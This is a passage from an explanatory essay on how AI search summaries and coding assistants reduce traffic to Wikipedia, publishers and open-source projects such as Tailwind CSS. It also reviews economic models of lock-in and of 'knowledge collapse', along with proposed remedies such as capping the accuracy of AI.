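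But the comparison may partly reflect the seasons. The earlier months run from winter into spring, while the later ones include the whole summer, when people probably look fewer things up. The comparison cancels this out only if the summer dip is equally deep among English and German readers, and 13 months of data can't show whether it usually is. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested a made-up launch date in March 2024 and found no effect, but this test also stops in April, before the summer. They calculate that the result would hold if the two editions had drifted apart after the launch by up to 40% of the largest change before it, so a drift as large as that earlier change could overturn the result. A third comparison, with Japanese articles, gives a fall of 16.5%, so the choice of comparison group matters.

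*What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the measure of search visits behind the estimate. Even if the estimate of 100 million visits a month is right, it is less than a tenth of the fall that Similarweb recorded. The two sources count visits differently, but Overviews in their first year can explain only a small part of Wikipedia's loss of readers.

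Chatbots may explain some of the rest. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan summarise a 2025 study in which Lyu and colleagues compared articles that closely resemble ChatGPT's output with articles that don't. After ChatGPT's launch, views of the similar articles fell more than views of the others, at least among popular, recently created articles. We would expect this if people were asking ChatGPT instead, because it is the best substitute for articles it can more or less reproduce.

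### Wikipedia's editors and donors

The same study found weaker evidence that people edited the similar articles less. The number of editors doesn't depend only on readership. English Wikipedia's active editors fell from about 51,000 in 2007 to about 31,000 in 2013, while its readership grew. Aaron Halfaker and colleagues attributed the decline largely to established editors and automated tools rejecting a growing share of newcomers' work. By the early 2020s the number had recovered to around 40,000.

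Wikipedia contributors seem to care whether anyone is reading. Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu found that after China blocked the site in 2005, contributors to the Chinese edition who lived elsewhere and could still edit it reduced their contributions by 42.8% on average. Those contributors had suddenly lost a large part of their audience and many fellow editors, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a gradual 5% or 8% fall in readership. It does suggest that a much larger loss of readers would reduce editing, even by people who can still reach the site.

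The effect on Wikipedia also depends on which readers leave. Someone who only wants a mountain's height was never likely to rewrite the article, and an Overview serves that person well. A visitor who reads closely enough to notice an error is more valuable to Wikipedia and probably less likely to stop at a summary. But many editors started by fixing something as small as a typo, and casual readers notice those too.

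The Foundation has warned that fewer visits may lead to fewer volunteers and fewer donors. Its total revenue still rose from about $180 million in 2022–23 to about $185 million in 2023–24, while Similarweb's count of visits was falling. Even so, at the Wikimania conference in July 2026 it set out a strategy to keep the encyclopedia from disappearing behind chatbots, according to *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?* (Claessens, 2026).

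### Clicks from search results to publishers

News sites and other commercial publishers lose money much sooner when people stop clicking. In the most widely quoted measurement, Pew recorded 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches that showed an AI summary and in 15% of those that didn't. They clicked a link inside the summary about 1% of the time.

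About 18% of the searches showed a summary. If the summaries caused the whole gap, people clicked on ordinary results in

0.18 × 8% + 0.82 × 15% = 13.7%

of all searches instead of 15%, which is a loss of about 8%. The summaries probably caused only part of it. Google tends to summarise when someone asks a question, and has little reason to do so when someone types the name of a shop in order to visit its website. Searches without a summary would therefore attract more clicks in any case.

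An experiment by Agarwal and Sen, which Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe, avoids this problem. Agarwal and Sen followed 1,000 people for two weeks and found that Overviews substantially reduced clicks to other sites and increased the share of searches that ended without a click. The effect was considerably larger than the one on Wikipedia. The participants had volunteered and were relatively active and knowledgeable, so other people may react less strongly.

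Google rejected Pew's findings, blaming flawed methods and isolated samples, according to EMARKETER's *Google denies that AI Overviews harm referral traffic, but data says otherwise*. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, Google said total clicks to websites were "relatively stable year-over-year" and that it was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits in which people don't immediately click back. Pixel Envy's *The Unknown Effect of Google A.I. Overviews on Search Traffic* points out that Google published no figures and didn't specify the flaws.

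Google and Pew could both be right. If people click 8% less often per search but search 9% more, total clicks stay about the same. Particular kinds of site can still lose many clicks when the total is stable. If Overviews answer factual questions while more people click through to shops, publishers of factual articles lose clicks and shops gain them.

Publishers' own records do show heavy losses. AI CERTs reports figures that the Reuters Institute compiled from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for publishers. Google search sent 33% fewer readers to about 2,500 outlets in the year to November 2025. Traffic from Google Discover, a feed that recommends articles without a search, fell by 21%. AI Overviews don't easily explain the fall in Discover traffic, and the year began in the month of an American presidential election, when interest in news was unusually high. So the 33% fairly describes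 the drop in search traffic, but it is a poor estimate of how much Overviews contributed to it.

Reddit is the main site that seems to have gained. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a 12% rise in comments, and Zhang, Cui and Zhang found that Overviews increased the number of people commenting. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that Reddit benefited because it seldom ranked near the top of ordinary results, whereas Overviews cite it often. Wikipedia already ranked near the top, so a citation in an Overview added little to its visibility. Overviews can therefore help one source and harm another, depending on how easily people found each one before.

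News publishers look more like Wikipedia than Reddit in this respect. According to Fortune (2025), news organisations received about 5% of the links in both Overviews and standard results. However, people click on links in Overviews far less often. Google has offered publishers Offerwall, a tool that lets readers pay a small fee for an article, watch an advertisement or complete a survey. Columbia Journalism Review notes that many of these ideas, including payment per article, have already failed elsewhere.

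### Tailwind CSS

The link between visits and income is easiest to follow in a small company. Tailwind CSS is a free toolkit for styling web pages, used by 51% of respondents to a 2025 survey of web developers (Nichols, 2026, *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition*). The company behind it, Tailwind Labs, made money by selling ready-made page components, which developers discovered when they looked something up in the free documentation.

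In January 2026 the founder, Adam Wathan, said that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, even though Tailwind was growing faster than ever. In the statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, he blamed "the brutal impact AI has had on our business". He had just laid off three of the company's four engineers. Gooding (2026), in *Tailwind CSS Announces 75% Layoffs as LLMs Reshape OSS Business Models*, reports Wathan's calculation that within about six months the company would be unable to pay its staff.

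The figures came out because a contributor had offered to add a version of the documentation that AI models could read easily. Wathan refused, saying it would further reduce visits and the number of people who learned about the paid products. Many users found this perverse, since they wanted their assistants to use Tailwind correctly. As Gooding points out, assistants could already read the ordinary pages, so the refusal probably made little difference.

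Lost visits explain only part of the fall in revenue. If sales per visit had stayed the same, 40% fewer visits would have cut revenue by 40%. Revenue actually fell by about 80%, so each remaining visit brought in only about a third as much as before. One likely reason is that assistants can write page components themselves, so they compete with the product as well as keeping people away from the pages where Tailwind advertised it. Another, unrelated to AI, is that Tailwind sold lifetime access, at $299 for an individual and $979 for a team, so it needed a constant supply of new customers. Its sales would probably have slowed eventually anyway.

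Vercel, Google AI Studio, Gumroad, Lovable and Macroscope promised sponsorship within days of the announcement, according to PPC Land. In September Shopify, the e-commerce company, agreed to buy Tailwind Labs. Wathan writes in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* that developers and their automated systems now install the toolkit over 110 million times a week. It will remain free and open source, and the same team will maintain it, but Tailwind Labs has stopped selling its paid products to new customers.

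The free toolkit has therefore outlived the business that paid for it. Its users have lost little so far, although they now depend on Shopify's willingness to fund it. Wathan's reason for rejecting AI-friendly documentation also no longer applies, since the documentation no longer needs to generate sales. After Vercel acquired Nuxt, another web development project, the Nuxt team made its paid components free and published documentation designed for assistants.

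Few projects can expect the same rescue. Shopify had built much of its own product on Tailwind, so it had a strong interest in Tailwind's survival. A tool with a few thousand users could lose the same share of its income without any large company noticing.

### A model of open source under AI coding

Tailwind could be an unlucky company or an early example of a general problem. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, built an economic model to find out when the problem would be general. "Vibe coding" means letting an AI agent build software from instructions, often without reading the manuals of the free packages that the agent chooses. The model has six main assumptions:

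1. Developers pay to build a package before they know how good it will be.
2. They then decide whether to share it, which costs a fixed amount for packaging, documentation and maintenance.
3. Users choose among the shared packages, and better ones attract more users.
4. Each user who works with a package directly brings its developer some reward, such as reputation, job offers or customers.
5. Users who work through an AI agent bring no reward.
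6. Developers use existing packages to build new ones, so a poorer stock of packages makes building more expensive.

In the model, the number of shared packages is proportional to the average reward per user divided by the cost of sharing. If 70% of users work through AI, the average reward falls by 70%, and so does the number of packages. But AI also makes every package easier to use, which makes new software cheaper to build. The table shows the overall result when 70% of use goes through AI, calculated from the paper's formulas and preferred values.

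| Quantity | Change |
|---|---|
| Usefulness of a given package | +49% |
| New projects that developers start | −74% |
| Packages shared | −70% |
| Average quality of shared packages | −5% |
| Users' overall benefit | −36% |

Users lose mainly because they have far fewer packages to choose from, so they are less likely to find one that suits their task. Lower development costs do little to prevent this, since they offset only about an 11% fall in developers' reward when 70% of use goes through AI. To keep developers starting as many projects as before, AI users would have to bring developers at least 84% as much reward as direct users do. Otherwise, at least 84% of developers' reward would have to come from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants or contracts with large companies.

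These results depend heavily on how much AI improves the experience of using a package. The 49% figure is based on experiments in which coding assistants raised programmers' productivity by 26% to 56%, and agents have improved a lot since then. With the paper's other values unchanged, users would break even if AI made packages about 2.2 times as useful. But better agents would also attract more users, and if 90% of use went through AI, the break-even point would rise to about 4.6 times.

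The model also assumes that the cost of sharing a package is fixed. That is doubtful because assistants are good at writing documentation and preparing packages for release. If they reduced the cost by 70%, as much as the reward falls, the number of shared packages wouldn't fall, though their average quality would. But AI also adds to maintainers' work. Koren and colleagues cite the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, who found that 20% of the security reports the project received in 2025 were AI-generated junk, which took up volunteers' time.

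Critics have mostly disputed the assumption about reward. Whitacre (2026), in *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money*, accepts that businesses like Tailwind's are in trouble, but argues that open source is a way for communities to develop software and was never a business model. He points to OpenClaw, which its creator built largely with AI and which became the 14th most popular project on the code-sharing site GitHub within three months. Early popularity doesn't show whether anyone will maintain a project after five years, and Whitacre agrees that AI makes new sources of funding more urgent. The developer huizhou92, in *Will “Vibe Coding” Kill Open Source?*, also doubts that open source depends on direct contact between users and maintainers as much as the model assumes.

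Koren and colleagues cite figures that partly support the critics. A 2024 survey estimated that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly through their employees' working time. A company that pays staff to maintain a package because its own products need it has no reason to stop when other users switch to agents. The paper's alarming title best fits projects that depend entirely on their users' attention, which are likely to be small and run by individuals.

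There is also direct evidence that AI can make developers more active in open source. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023, and *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared GitHub users there with users in France and Portugal, using a total sample of 88,022 people. Losing access reduced Italian developers' output by 6.4%. Regaining it raised their knowledge sharing (code reviews, discussions and reports of problems) by 9.6%. Kreitmeir and Raschky's earlier study of the ban found no significant overall effect on output, but it covered only four days on either side.

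In 2023, though, developers mostly used ChatGPT for advice or snippets of code and still chose the packages themselves. Koren and colleagues' model also predicts gains when AI helps developers build software and users still deal with projects directly. The decline they fear comes later, when agents handle the packages. In the team's later experiments with six coding models, packages the models often recommended gained many downloads but little of the engagement that sustains maintainers. This supports the assumption that AI users bring maintainers little reward, but doesn't show that maintainers give up because of it.

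### Documentation written for agents

Programmers may keep writing documentation even if fewer people visit it. They have always tended to put off writing it, but an assistant can now draft a reference page from the code in minutes. DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, estimated in 2024 that a 25% increase in a team's use of AI was associated with a 7.5% improvement in the quality of its documentation. The link could be weaker than it looks, because respondents rated their own documentation, and well-organised teams may both write better documentation and adopt AI sooner.

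Projects have also started writing for agents directly. Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt, with a short summary of the site and links to its main pages, each with a one-line description. According to specification.website, the first version of the format left agents to guess where the file was. The second version fixed this and left the contents unchanged. The forum software Discourse generates the file automatically.

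Projects have a strong reason to write documentation for AI agents, because the underlying models' knowledge is often out of date. In *Automatically generated llms.txt*, a discussion on Discourse's own forum, a developer explains that AI models' knowledge of the software is very good for the version of two years ago but doesn't cover newer features. If a company wants agents to use its latest version correctly, someone has to write down what has changed. The developer recommends keeping the llms.txt file short, because a long one takes up much of the text an agent can handle at once.

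A second kind of file, often called AGENTS.md, gives coding agents instructions for working on a particular project, such as how to run its tests. Worawalan Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues examined 2,303 such files from 1,925 projects in 2025. They found that the files were complex and hard to read, and that developers kept extending them in small steps, much as they do with configuration settings. Some companies may be able to charge for such instructions. TechIssuesToday describes a commenter's claim that Tailwind was already giving its sponsors an AGENTS.md file.

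The amount of documentation is therefore a poor guide to whether people can still use it. A project could double its text by adding agent instructions while its tutorial for beginners goes out of date. Agents don't need a gentle introduction, and a tutorial with fewer readers gets fewer complaints about its errors. Newcomers usually need to know why a project works the way it does, which a list of commands rarely explains, although people can read the agent files too and some may prefer a short list to a long manual. A fair test would compare how many of the same tasks programmers complete without an assistant, using a project's documentation from 2022 and from today.

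## When a decline feeds on itself: models of lock-in and knowledge collapse

A self-reinforcing decline, like the map publisher's, can continue until the alternative disappears, or it can level off before then. Economists have built models to determine which will happen. The best-known ones, from the 1980s, concern rival technologies that improve as more people adopt them. A model from 2026 concerns AI and the knowledge that people build by working things out for themselves.

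### Tools that improve as more people adopt them

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, considers two technologies, A and B, each of which becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Half of the people naturally prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment.

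Suppose that B's supporters value it at 10 units more than A when equal numbers of people use each, and that every adopter adds 0.5 units to the value of the technology they choose. B's supporters will switch to A when its lead makes up for their preference:

0.5 × lead = 10, so lead = 20.

Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, everyone who arrives chooses A. B's supporters are then locked in to A, although they would prefer B if as many people used it. If A's supporters feel equally strongly, everyone chooses B once it is more than 20 ahead. Until one technology gets that far ahead, the lead rises and falls like a gambler's winnings from tossing a coin. A gambler takes 20² = 400 tosses on average to get 20 ahead or behind, so one technology would typically take over after about 400 adoptions, but nobody could predict which.

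Arthur (1983) derived the general rule in an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. People switch when the rival technology's lead reaches the strength of their preference divided by the gain from each adopter, so strong preferences help a technology survive. If A's supporters preferred it by only 5 units, they would switch once B led by 10, and B would win two times in three.

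The technology that wins can also be worse for everyone. In a second example, reproduced in Puffert's survey *Path dependence*, everyone has the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 0.1 with each further one, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. The first person picks A, and so does everyone after that. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if they had all picked it instead.

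A small subsidy can't undo lock-in. If A leads by 60 in the first example, B's supporters get 20 units more from A than from B, so they would still choose A if paid 10 units to choose B. The payment needed rises by 0.5 with each new adopter of A. A subsidy is much cheaper before the market has tipped, when it may not be obvious that one is needed.

The result depends on a technology continuing to gain value as more people use it. If those gains stopped at 15 users, A's advantage from its popularity could never exceed 7.5 units, and B's supporters would keep choosing B. Walking maps probably fit this case, since a paper map is about as useful to its owner however many other walkers have one, as long as somebody still prints it. A question-and-answer forum is closer to Arthur's assumption, because more users mean more answers.

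### The dispute over harmful lock-in

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, explains that Christopher Sholes arranged the letters by trial and error to stop the type bars of an early typewriter from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. People then developed touch typing for QWERTY. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave new typists more reason to learn QWERTY. By the mid-1890s it was becoming the standard, just as better typewriter designs were removing the original reason for it.

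David attributes the lock-in to three conditions:

- Typists and machines have to match.
- A keyboard becomes cheaper to use as it becomes more common.
- Typists can't easily unlearn a layout.

Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so they adapted their machines to people's habits. David called the result the "wrong system" and cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days.

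*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that the QWERTY keyboard is inferior. According to Puffert, it showed that the claims for the rival Dvorak layout rested on dubious experiments, and it cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6%. Puffert also reports an estimate of about 10% by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman. Neither figure seems large enough to justify retraining the world's typists. *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) goes further and concludes that QWERTY and its relatives were highly efficient for their users' needs.

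Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that harmful lock-in is generally rare, because if people can see that B will eventually be better, someone can profit by getting them to adopt it. For example, B's owner could sell it below cost at first and raise the price later. A bad outcome should therefore last only when fixing it would cost more than it is worth.

Puffert thinks that people often lack the foresight this requires, and gives an example where the harm was large. British railways kept using tiny coal wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Replacing them would have cut operating costs by about 56%, according to research by Peter Scott that Puffert cites. But collieries and other private companies owned many of the wagons, regulations obliged the railways to carry these wagons or pay compensation, and most of the savings would come only after a large share had been replaced. The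 wagons were replaced after the government nationalised the railways and the coal industry.

Liebowitz and Margolis's argument also needs someone who would gain by rescuing the better option. A software company can subsidise its first customers and recover the money later. Nobody is in that position for Wikipedia or for a volunteer forum whose old answers are free to copy. Stack Overflow has an owner, but that owner can earn money from other products even when few people post questions. So their case for optimism is weaker for many alternatives to search engines and AI assistants than for typewriters.

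In *Tools for Conviviality*, the social critic Ivan Illich (1973) uses "radical monopoly" for the dominance of a type of product rather than a brand. A drinks company that drives out its rivals has an ordinary monopoly, while cars have a radical monopoly in a city like Los Angeles, because planners have built it around driving and people can hardly get about on foot. This would be true even if twenty car makers competed there. The court's remedies against Google are aimed only at ordinary monopoly.

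In Arthur's model, the losing technology stops improving but gets no worse. In Illich's account, pedestrians end up worse off than before cars arrived, because the shops have moved further away. AI assistants could do similar damage if they discourage people from producing the knowledge that everyone uses.

### The knowledge-collapse model

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model this possibility. They assume that a good decision takes two kinds of knowledge. *General knowledge* is useful to everyone, such as how a disease works. *Context-specific knowledge* concerns one case, such as a particular patient's symptoms. In the model, each makes the other more valuable, and context-specific knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge.

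When people make an effort to learn, they gain knowledge that solves their own problem and also add to the general knowledge that others can use. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes their own system and also learns something that would help others, but their reward comes almost entirely from the fix. Each person adds so little to general knowledge that they ignore this contribution when deciding how hard to work, although everyone's contributions together maintain that knowledge.

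The AI in the model provides only context-specific recommendations. It tells the programmer how to fix this bug, so the programmer has less reason to investigate, and the lesson for others never appears. General knowledge then changes from one period to the next according to this equation:

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λE(t)) + Σ²

- **X(t)** is the stock of general knowledge in period t. Acemoglu and colleagues treat general knowledge as an estimate of something uncertain and measure it by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. A higher X means a better estimate.
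- **E(t)** is the total effort that people in the community make in that period.
- **λ** is the amount of precision that each unit of effort adds.
- **Σ²** is the variance added between periods because the world changes, for example when a new disease appears or a new software version comes out.

In each period, then, people add λE to the stock, and change wears some of it away. If Σ² is 0.1 and people steadily contribute λE = 1, the stock settles at 2.70:

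1/(2.70 + 1) + 0.1 = 0.370 = 1/2.70.

If the contribution falls by 75%, to 0.25, the stock of knowledge eventually falls by 46%, from 2.70 to 1.46. It settles there because 1/(1.46 + 0.25) + 0.1 = 0.685 = 1/1.46. The fall is gradual, with the stock at 2.28 after one period, 2.02 after two and 1.85 after three. The stock falls by a smaller percentage than the contribution because a smaller stock loses less when the world changes.

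In the model, an estimate is useful if it falls within a fixed distance of the truth. General knowledge meets that standard 90% of the time when X is 2.70 and 77% of the time when X is 1.46.

### How less knowledge leads to less effort

A fall in knowledge also reduces effort, in addition to the outside causes considered so far. For example, a doctor who is often wrong about how a disease works benefits less from understanding a patient's symptoms. When general knowledge is good enough 77% of the time instead of 90%, the benefit of learning about one's own case is 14% lower.

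In the model, a more accurate AI lowers the return to effort, and the *effort elasticity* measures how sharply people cut their effort in response. If the return falls by 14%, people with an elasticity of 1 cut their effort by 14%, and people with an elasticity of 5 cut it by 53%.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that the critical value of the elasticity is 4. When X is close to zero, halving it cuts the contribution needed to maintain it to a quarter. If the elasticity is 2, the contribution people choose to make falls only by half, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers. If the elasticity is 6, their contribution falls to an eighth, which is too little, so knowledge falls further. At an elasticity of 4, their contribution also falls to a quarter, matching the fall in the contribution needed.

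The table uses invented figures and a simplified version of the model, with Σ² = 0.1 and an elasticity of 6, to show how this can produce two stable outcomes. The more accurate AI lowers the return to effort by 6.5%, which cuts contributions by a third.

| General knowledge (X) | Contribution needed to maintain it | Contribution with less accurate AI | Contribution with more accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
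| 0.25 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.026 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.152 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.537 | 0.358 |
| 3 | 1.286 | 0.890 | 0.593 |

With the less accurate AI, people contribute more than enough when X is 0.5, 1 or 2, so knowledge grows until it settles at about 2.2. But if a community starts below a tipping point of about 0.4, or a shock pushes it below, knowledge dwindles towards zero. With the more accurate AI, people contribute too little at every level, and knowledge collapses wherever it starts.

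As the AI improves, the stable level of knowledge falls from 2.2 to about 1, then suddenly disappears. Someone tracking the stock of knowledge during the fall would see a moderate decline and no sign that the next small improvement in the AI would eliminate the stable level.

If the elasticity is below 4, there is no such trap, and any community with some general knowledge settles at the same positive level. More accurate AI still lowers that level, but it does not make knowledge collapse.

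### Why more accurate AI can leave people worse off

Suppose a decision succeeds only if both general and context-specific knowledge are good enough. Without AI, general knowledge is good enough 90% of the time and context-specific knowledge 60% of the time, so 54% of decisions succeed. A fairly accurate AI raises the figure for context-specific knowledge to 85%. Because people make less effort, the figure for general knowledge eventually falls to 85%, and 72% of decisions succeed. A nearly perfect AI raises context-specific knowledge to 99%, but general knowledge falls to 60%, and only 59% of decisions succeed. These figures are invented and leave out the effort people save, which would make up for some of the later loss.

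Acemoglu and colleagues show that, under a mild technical condition, long-run welfare follows this pattern, rising with the AI's accuracy up to some point and then falling. It falls because an AI that is already right most of the time has little room to improve, while each further loss of general knowledge does more damage than the last. Each person in the model is still right to use the AI, and would be worse off in the short run without it.

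An elasticity below 4 rules out the trap and the sudden drop, but an extremely accurate AI could still do a great deal of harm. Welfare peaks at some level of accuracy and approaches zero as the AI becomes perfect, because people eventually stop making any effort.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* is purely theoretical and doesn't estimate the effort elasticity. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider this the most important gap. An elasticity of 4 is high, since a 10% fall in the return to effort would cut effort by about a third. Licences, reputations and the risk of being sued keep doctors and engineers learning, but people working on something they will do only once have none of these incentives. The elasticity probably differs a great deal between activities, so a collapse in one wouldn't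 imply a collapse in others.

The evidence from Stack Overflow can't settle the question, even though new questions there have fallen by 99% since ChatGPT's launch. People can stop posting on a website much more easily than they can stop learning. Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams that get AI assistants at different times, but acknowledge that this would measure public contributions rather than effort itself. They also define elasticity as the response to the AI's accuracy, whereas the threshold of 4 applies to the response to the return on effort, so a measurement of their elasticity could not be compared directly with that threshold.

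A second objection is that AI can produce general knowledge itself. Kallel and El Louadi point to AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to biologists everywhere. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves cite Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues (2022), whose AI system discovered faster ways of multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). A computer can confirm that such a method works and anyone can then use it, so it adds to general knowledge.

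Acemoglu and colleagues anticipate this in an extension where machines add a fixed amount to the stock each period, which makes total collapse impossible. In the simplified model behind the table, a machine contribution of only 0.05 per period, about a twelfth of what people contributed at the earlier stable level of 2.2, would stop the collapse under the more accurate AI and hold X at about 1.6. More accurate recommendations still reduce general knowledge in the extension, but only because the machine contribution stays the same as they improve. If better AI also discovers more, general knowledge could rise.

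How much this helps depends on the subject. A computer can check a proof, so a false one does little harm. There is no similar way to check whether a treatment works in elderly patients or why a town's bus service keeps failing, and somebody has to collect the facts. The objection is therefore strong for mathematics and parts of biology, and weaker where new knowledge comes from people noticing things at work.

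AI can also help people share what they learn, for example by turning a quick fix into readable documentation. In one version of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues assume that better AI improves the pooling of knowledge as well as recommendations. General knowledge still dwindles if pooling improves too slowly, but less improvement is needed to prevent this when people's effort is less elastic.

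In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model is identical. Real communities include older experts who teach and correct others for the sake of their apprentices or their own reputation. Good AI advice on individual cases doesn't weaken those motives. Robbins compares these older experts to grandmothers in hunter-gatherer societies, who remain economically productive after their childbearing years and help feed and raise the young. In the equation, the experts have the same effect as the machine contribution, so a few of them could prevent total collapse.

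This is a serious weakness in the most extreme version of the result, but AI may affect such experts more than Robbins suggests. Audience size seems to have mattered to contributors to both Stack Overflow and Chinese Wikipedia. Experts also start as beginners, so if fewer beginners learn a subject now, there will be fewer experts to teach it in thirty years, and the contribution Robbins counts on will shrink.

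Kallel and El Louadi also point out that public reasoning may have moved instead of disappearing. Programmers who no longer post on a forum may still work through the same problems in private chats or on company wikis. People would then be learning as much as ever, but general knowledge in the model would still fall, because it depends on how many people can use each contribution. Suppose a community that contributes 1 per period splits into ten companies that keep their notes to themselves. Each company can use only its own 0.1, so its stock of general knowledge settles at 0.95 instead of 2.70, although total effort hasn't changed. General knowledge is then good enough 67% of the time instead of 90%.

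People could also use the effort that AI saves to solve harder problems and share the solutions. Kallel and El Louadi accept that this would undermine the model if it happened systematically. The evidence is mixed. Rough figures for Stack Overflow show that advanced questions fell by 86%, but programmers in Italy shared more on GitHub after they regained access to ChatGPT.

One of the tests that Kallel and El Louadi suggest doesn't fit the original model. They expect AI recommendations to get worse in fields where general knowledge has declined, because the AI draws on the same knowledge. But Acemoglu and colleagues hold the AI's accuracy fixed, and in their model people become less able to use its recommendations. Finding that AI advice keeps improving would therefore not refute the model. A better test would be whether people with equally good AI advice make worse decisions in fields where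 general knowledge has declined.

That prediction depends on the assumption that context-specific advice is worthless without general knowledge. This is plausible when a doctor has to interpret a recommendation, but less so when an AI agent carries out the whole task. The user may not need general knowledge then, just as a driver can follow a phone's directions without understanding the road network. If good advice alone were enough for most decisions, losing general knowledge would do much less harm, at least while the agents worked.

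### One shared assistant or many specialised ones

The knowledge-collapse model is about whether people produce knowledge, while *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines how an AI combines what people already believe. In its model, each person starts with one independent clue about the truth, then repeatedly averages their belief with those of the people they listen to. Everyone eventually agrees, but well-connected groups have too much influence on the result.

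Suppose a majority group is twice the size of a minority, and people are four times as likely to be connected to a member of their own group as to someone in the other. The majority ends up with 75% of the influence, more than the 67% that would match its share of the population. An AI that learns from everyone's beliefs and reports back to them can correct this imbalance or make it worse. If both groups rely on the AI equally and more than 80% of its training weight falls on the majority, it always makes the imbalance worse.

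Giving the minority extra weight helps only when the groups are moderately separated. The weight that works depends on how people are connected and how much they rely on the AI, and developers don't know either precisely. The main result is that if the AI updates too quickly on beliefs it has already influenced, practically no choice of weights improves learning in all the situations considered. Some choices do if it updates slowly enough. This standard is demanding because the AI has to help at every level of reliance in either group, so a fast-updating AI could still improve learning in many particular cases.

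Specialised assistants do better in the model. If each one learns from the group that knows its subject, and that group relies on it more than outsiders do, learning improves on every topic. Replacing the specialised assistants with a single general one makes learning worse on at least one topic. The advantage partly follows from the assumption that each specialised assistant learns from the right people, which may be difficult to arrange. But the result suggests that losing a local newspaper or a specialist forum can do harm even when a general assistant can answer the same questions.

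### A cap on accuracy

If AI can be too accurate for society's good, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar propose "garbling", in which a regulator adds random noise to the AI's recommendations. If the AI has precision a and the noise has precision n, users receive recommendations with precision 1/(1/a + 1/n). For example, if both are 10, the result is 5.

They prove that when a collapse trap exists, the best policy of this kind has two phases. First, the regulator suppresses the recommendations entirely, so that people have to learn for themselves and general knowledge recovers beyond the tipping point. Then the regulator permits recommendations up to the accuracy that maximises long-run welfare. The first phase is unnecessary if general knowledge is already high enough, and the cap is unnecessary if the AI is still less accurate than that.

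The proof compares policies by average welfare over an infinite future, so it gives no weight to losses during a temporary moratorium, however long it lasts. Those losses would fall on people who needed good medical advice at the time. The regulator would also have to know the best level of accuracy, which depends on the unmeasured elasticity. Aiming too high could be disastrous because the best level can be close to the level at which knowledge collapses. For a very large community with an elasticity of 6, the best level is about 86% of the collapse level.

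A limit on accuracy would also be hard to enforce. Kallel and El Louadi point out that no company wants to degrade its own product, and that a country acting alone would put its firms at a disadvantage. The limit would also be hard to define or verify because accuracy has many dimensions. Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, argues that the United States in particular has strong reasons to resist reforms that would protect shared knowledge, because it earns money and influence from predicting people's behaviour. Robbins objects to the principle of limiting accuracy, and would rather pay senior experts to check and correct what AI systems produce than suppress good advice to make people work harder.

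A narrower version is more realistic. The hints-only tutor in the Turkish school experiment deliberately limited how much the assistant did for the student, which a school can justify because the purpose is learning. Kallel and El Louadi likewise think individual professions could set their own rules, or developers could add warnings like those on medicines. A hospital might ask trainees to record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

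The MIT Stone Center's summary of the research, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), still presents the cap as one option but says that other ways of reducing reliance may also work. In the model, enlarging the group that shares each contribution always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely, without requiring worse AI. The returns diminish because the AI accuracy that a community can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of its size. Kallel and El Louadi consider enlarging the group far more promising than the cap, since developers have much less reason to oppose better forums and open archives than a limit on their products.

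## Whether assistants can do without the writing they displace

The model of knowledge collapse holds the accuracy of AI fixed while people's own knowledge declines. In practice that accuracy may depend on people's knowledge, because companies trained their assistants partly on the forums and manuals that people now use less.

GPS doesn't depend on paper maps, since the satellites broadcast the same signal whether or not anyone buys one. A phone also needs road data, but someone has to survey the roads for the digital map even if no one prints a paper one. A search engine needs the pages it lists, but it also sends them visitors. An assistant needs other people's writing too, but it sends few visitors to the sites that publish it.

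Older models depended directly on forums. In *Beyond Code Snippets*, Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026) tested two models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on 482 Stack Overflow questions about Java projects. The models averaged about 58%, and many of their high scores came from repeating the Stack Overflow answer word for word. They did worse on questions posted after their training data ended.

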